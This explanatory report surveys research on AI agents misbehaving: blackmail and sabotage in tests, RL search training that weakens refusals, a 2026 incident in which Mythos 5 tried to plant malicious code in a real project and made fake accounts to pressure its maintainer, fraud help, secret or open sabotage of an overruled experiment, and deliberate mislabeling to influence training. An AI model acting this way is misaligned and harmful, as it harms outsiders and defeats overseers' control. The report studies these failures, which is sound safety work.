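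1. The safety training accidentally rewarded misconduct.
2. Other training, meant to improve the model's abilities, had harmful side effects in these scenarios.
3. The safety training did not cover such situations, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used models to chat.

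In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. Safety training therefore seems to have tied good conduct partly to the Claude character. With another name, the model may treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continue it the way science fiction often does.

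If the misbehavior comes from pretraining, changing what the model learns there should reduce it, even if later training stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it the usual fine-tuning on chat. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. A larger collection also included documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Training on this collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

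They also prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and then trained all four with RL on tasks that reward harmless behavior. Behavior improved in every version, including the one without the documents, and the versions that started out better stayed ahead.

This is good evidence against the first hypothesis, since safety training that rewarded misconduct should have made the models worse. It is weaker evidence against the second, because the RL in this experiment covered only harmlessness and so could not reveal side effects of training on code or math. Better safety data could also offset damage from another source, so a successful remedy does not identify the cause. Researchers could test the second hypothesis directly by training two copies of a model, one with the RL for coding and other abilities and one without it.

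### Showing restraint and explaining it

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on situations like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an agent has a strong goal and a tempting, unethical way to reach it. They then used SFT to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 attempts in which the model resisted the temptation. The average rate of misconduct across blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

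Choosing the examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude, was bad at judging how to behave in such settings. So the reward from chat training may have had the same gap as the resulting policy, in which case more RL against that reward would not have closed it.

They then changed how the examples were written. They generated each response with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as one to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The action was the same as before, but the response was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation rather than leave the temptation unmentioned. Training on responses generated with the best instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%.

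The most efficient data consisted of chats, with no agents, in which a user facing a dilemma asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model only has to give a thoughtful answer.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Agent resists and discusses the ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
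| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice on a user's dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the ranking.

To make the advice data, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, not much lower than with no added data. The content of the responses therefore mattered far more than whether the examples came from chats or agents.

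"Reasons" here means the explanation in the visible response, since these datasets did not use the model's separate thinking mode. The comparison doesn't establish that learning reasons caused the improvement, because an instruction that encourages ethical discussion, or a rewrite based on the constitution, can improve a response in several ways at once.

### Doing well on the test and behaving well elsewhere

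The agent examples closely resembled the test, so a low score after training on them might reflect familiarity with that kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues checked this with a broader automated assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of agent examples, even though the model trained on the large set had done equally well on the original test.

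Anthropic had already released two models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, with some training on agent scenarios like these. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore make the test less informative, because the score improves more than the behavior it is meant to measure.

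Kutasov and colleagues tested a milder change that made the safety training look slightly more like agent work. They took RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions, without changing the request. The tools were never useful for fulfilling it. Mixing in these tasks produced a small but significant improvement on the agent scenarios. Because the tool descriptions and the new instructions were added together, the result does not show how much the tool descriptions contributed.

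### How both views can use the result

The case of Claude 4 supports the view that agents need their own safety training. The model had extensive safety training, but much of its good conduct in chat did not carry over when it had to act. Developers who assume that a safe chatbot will make a safe agent could run into the same problem.

The remedy supports the opposing view. Anthropic closed most of the gap with better examples and ordinary SFT, and Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards. Neither method needed a new algorithm. If the lack of tools in the training data had been the main obstacle, training on three million tokens of advice should have done little for an agent.

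These results suggest that Claude 4's problem came mostly from poor coverage and quality in its training data. Training on chat can teach conduct that carries over to agents, but developers' existing chat data did not do so reliably, and Anthropic could only find that out by testing agents.

But the result covers a narrow range of agent work. In the blackmail case that *Teaching Claude Why* quotes, the agent reads emails and decides how to reply, with no access to other systems. An agent that spends hours failing at a task faces a different kind of pressure. Kutasov and colleagues tested mainly small and mid-sized models, and they do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

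### When training with tools weakens refusals

Claude 4 had gaps in its safety training, but an agent can also lose restraint that the model already had, sometimes just from being given a tool. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared five models with and without retrieval tools on requests involving bias or harm. The models refused less often with tools, and on the bias tests some refused even less often than versions altered to suppress refusals. Prompts asking for safe behavior did not fully offset this. The paper suggests that instructions to search and summarize focus the model on completing the task, making it less likely to consider whether it should.

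RL can weaken restraint further. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless factual questions with a search engine. They used PPO and GRPO, and rewarded correct final answers and correct formatting. They then gave each trained model harmful requests and compared it with the instruction-tuned model it started from.

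RL barely changed refusals in ordinary use, with scores before and after within a point of each other. When asked about a crime, a Qwen model might decline and then search for the crime's legal consequences, much as it did before RL. But the refusals were less complete than they looked, since the RL-trained Llama model with web search still sent harmful queries in 57% of cases.

The difference became much larger when a short instruction made the model search before it could refuse. The original models also became less safe, but the RL-trained models deteriorated further and often went on to make a series of harmful searches. The safety of their queries, as scored by another language model, fell by up to 69% relative to the original models. Their final answers also became less safe because they now relied on the search results.

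These results suggest that much of the inherited safety depended on the models refusing before they searched. The models had learned to refuse at the start of a response, and the refusal shaped the search that followed, so they lacked that protection when the search came first.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the reward. Search queries that closely repeat the user's question tend to find the answer, so training reinforces repetition, even though repeating a dangerous request is harmful in a way that repeating a trivia question is not. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose as the safety of searches fell. In the terms used earlier for abilities, the gradients for answering questions and for searching safely partly opposed each other.

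GRPO lowered the safety of searches more than PPO did. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because GRPO assigns credit uniformly, which strongly reinforces a query that copies the request. If they are right, a general weakness in credit assignment can also reduce safety. But PPO and GRPO differ in other ways, so comparing GRPO with and without step-level credit would be a better test.

To fix this, they compared the model's internal activity just before harmful and harmless searches, and took the average difference as a direction from harmless to harmful. During training, which still used only harmless questions, they subtracted a penalty from the reward when a query moved the model's internal state in the harmful direction. Within 200 steps, this restored the safety of searches to its original level without lowering accuracy, and it added only 0.3% to the computation.

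Both the failure and the remedy therefore fit within standard RL. The problem was easy to miss because an evaluation that gave the model a harmful request and checked for a refusal would have found almost nothing wrong. The experiments do not show how a commercial agent would behave, because its developer may add safety training after RL or filter its searches.

### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

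A model can also correctly say that an action is wrong and then take it. The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing Mythos 5, a restricted-access Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. After failing at its assigned task, the model tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, whom it described as a simulated character.

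Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. They took the record up to the point where the model was about to submit the code and summarised it using the same process as the original evaluation. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. From the same edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the plan. The model had the same information in both cases, so any difference comes from whether it was answering a question or carrying out the task.

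When asked about the attack after about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that it would be harmful and outside its task. When it continued the task instead, it went ahead with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models in this comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently went ahead in situations where they said it would cause harm. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear in three of them.

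Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this, and a test would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 was presumably trained with them too. If so, the methods that nearly eliminated blackmail in short scenarios did not prevent serious misconduct in a long one.

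Another possible explanation is that a direct question draws attention to the harm, while an agent working on a task may never consider it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attempts that went ahead contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 considered whether the maintainer was real, it often concluded for bad reasons that he was not. For instance, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although human developers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found favored continuing. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably driven by training that rewards finishing tasks.

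An explicit prohibition worked much better than facts about the harm. When the summary also told the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. That 12% failure rate is still alarming, but the contrast suggests that the model's ability to follow instructions carried over to the long task better than its ability to judge harm.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The incident was therefore not a fluke of sampling. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 broadly similar simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1%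 for the other four models.

These rates apply to situations that resemble the incident, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off, not to agent work in general. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched its own records for similar events, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. It found none as severe as the four it already knew about. All four came from cybersecurity tests in which Claude had been told, wrongly, that it had no internet access.

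Anthropic's newer models did much better in the 100 scenarios, but it is unclear why. They may have better values, or they may have behaved better because they recognized the test. They wrote that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge. It wrote in 89% of its attempts that the tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

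### Failures that remained in summer 2026

By 2026, Claude had largely stopped blackmailing in the original scenarios, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other failures in models from six companies. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they report agents that secretly changed research code, helped users commit fraud, mislabeled data to influence training, and coached people to disclose confidential information. Because they adjusted scenarios until something went wrong, the rates show that a failure recurs but are not a fair way to rank models.

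In the fraud scenario, a startup founder asks an agent to handle files and letters to investors while he closes the company. The files contain evidence of a suspicious payment to the founder. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote to the investors, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite board meeting minutes. In a similar run, the same model recognized the problem and refused to send the first letter.

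In 20 runs each, GPT-5.5 tampered with company records 13 times, DeepSeek V4 20 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. When a model refuses in chat, it is usually responding to a single, plainly harmful request. In these runs, the evidence of harm was scattered over several files and each request looked like routine office work, so the agent had to combine what it had read and be willing to stop partway through the job.

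Some agents had the opposite problem and acted on their own moral judgment without permission. In a simulated AI laboratory, an agent had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs, but most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 intervened openly in this way in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 5. Training a model to care more about harm would not fix this, because the model also has to learn to object openly and leave the decision to others.

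The mislabeling experiment found a similar failure in a single response without tools. A model had to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that responses with this label would be used to discourage such behavior in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When told that the "compliant" label would have that effect, they gave the wrong label in 16.7% and 3.3% of cases. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequences must have influenced the labels.

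Even with an explicit option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave false labels in 26.7% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview in 4.4%. Since the task is a single exchange, the gap between chat and agents cannot explain this failure. Training that teaches ethical reasoning might contribute to it, if a model learns to act on its ethical conclusions but not to respect the limits of its role. One could test this by running the same labeling task on two copies of a model, one trained on examples that include reasons and one on examples that don't.
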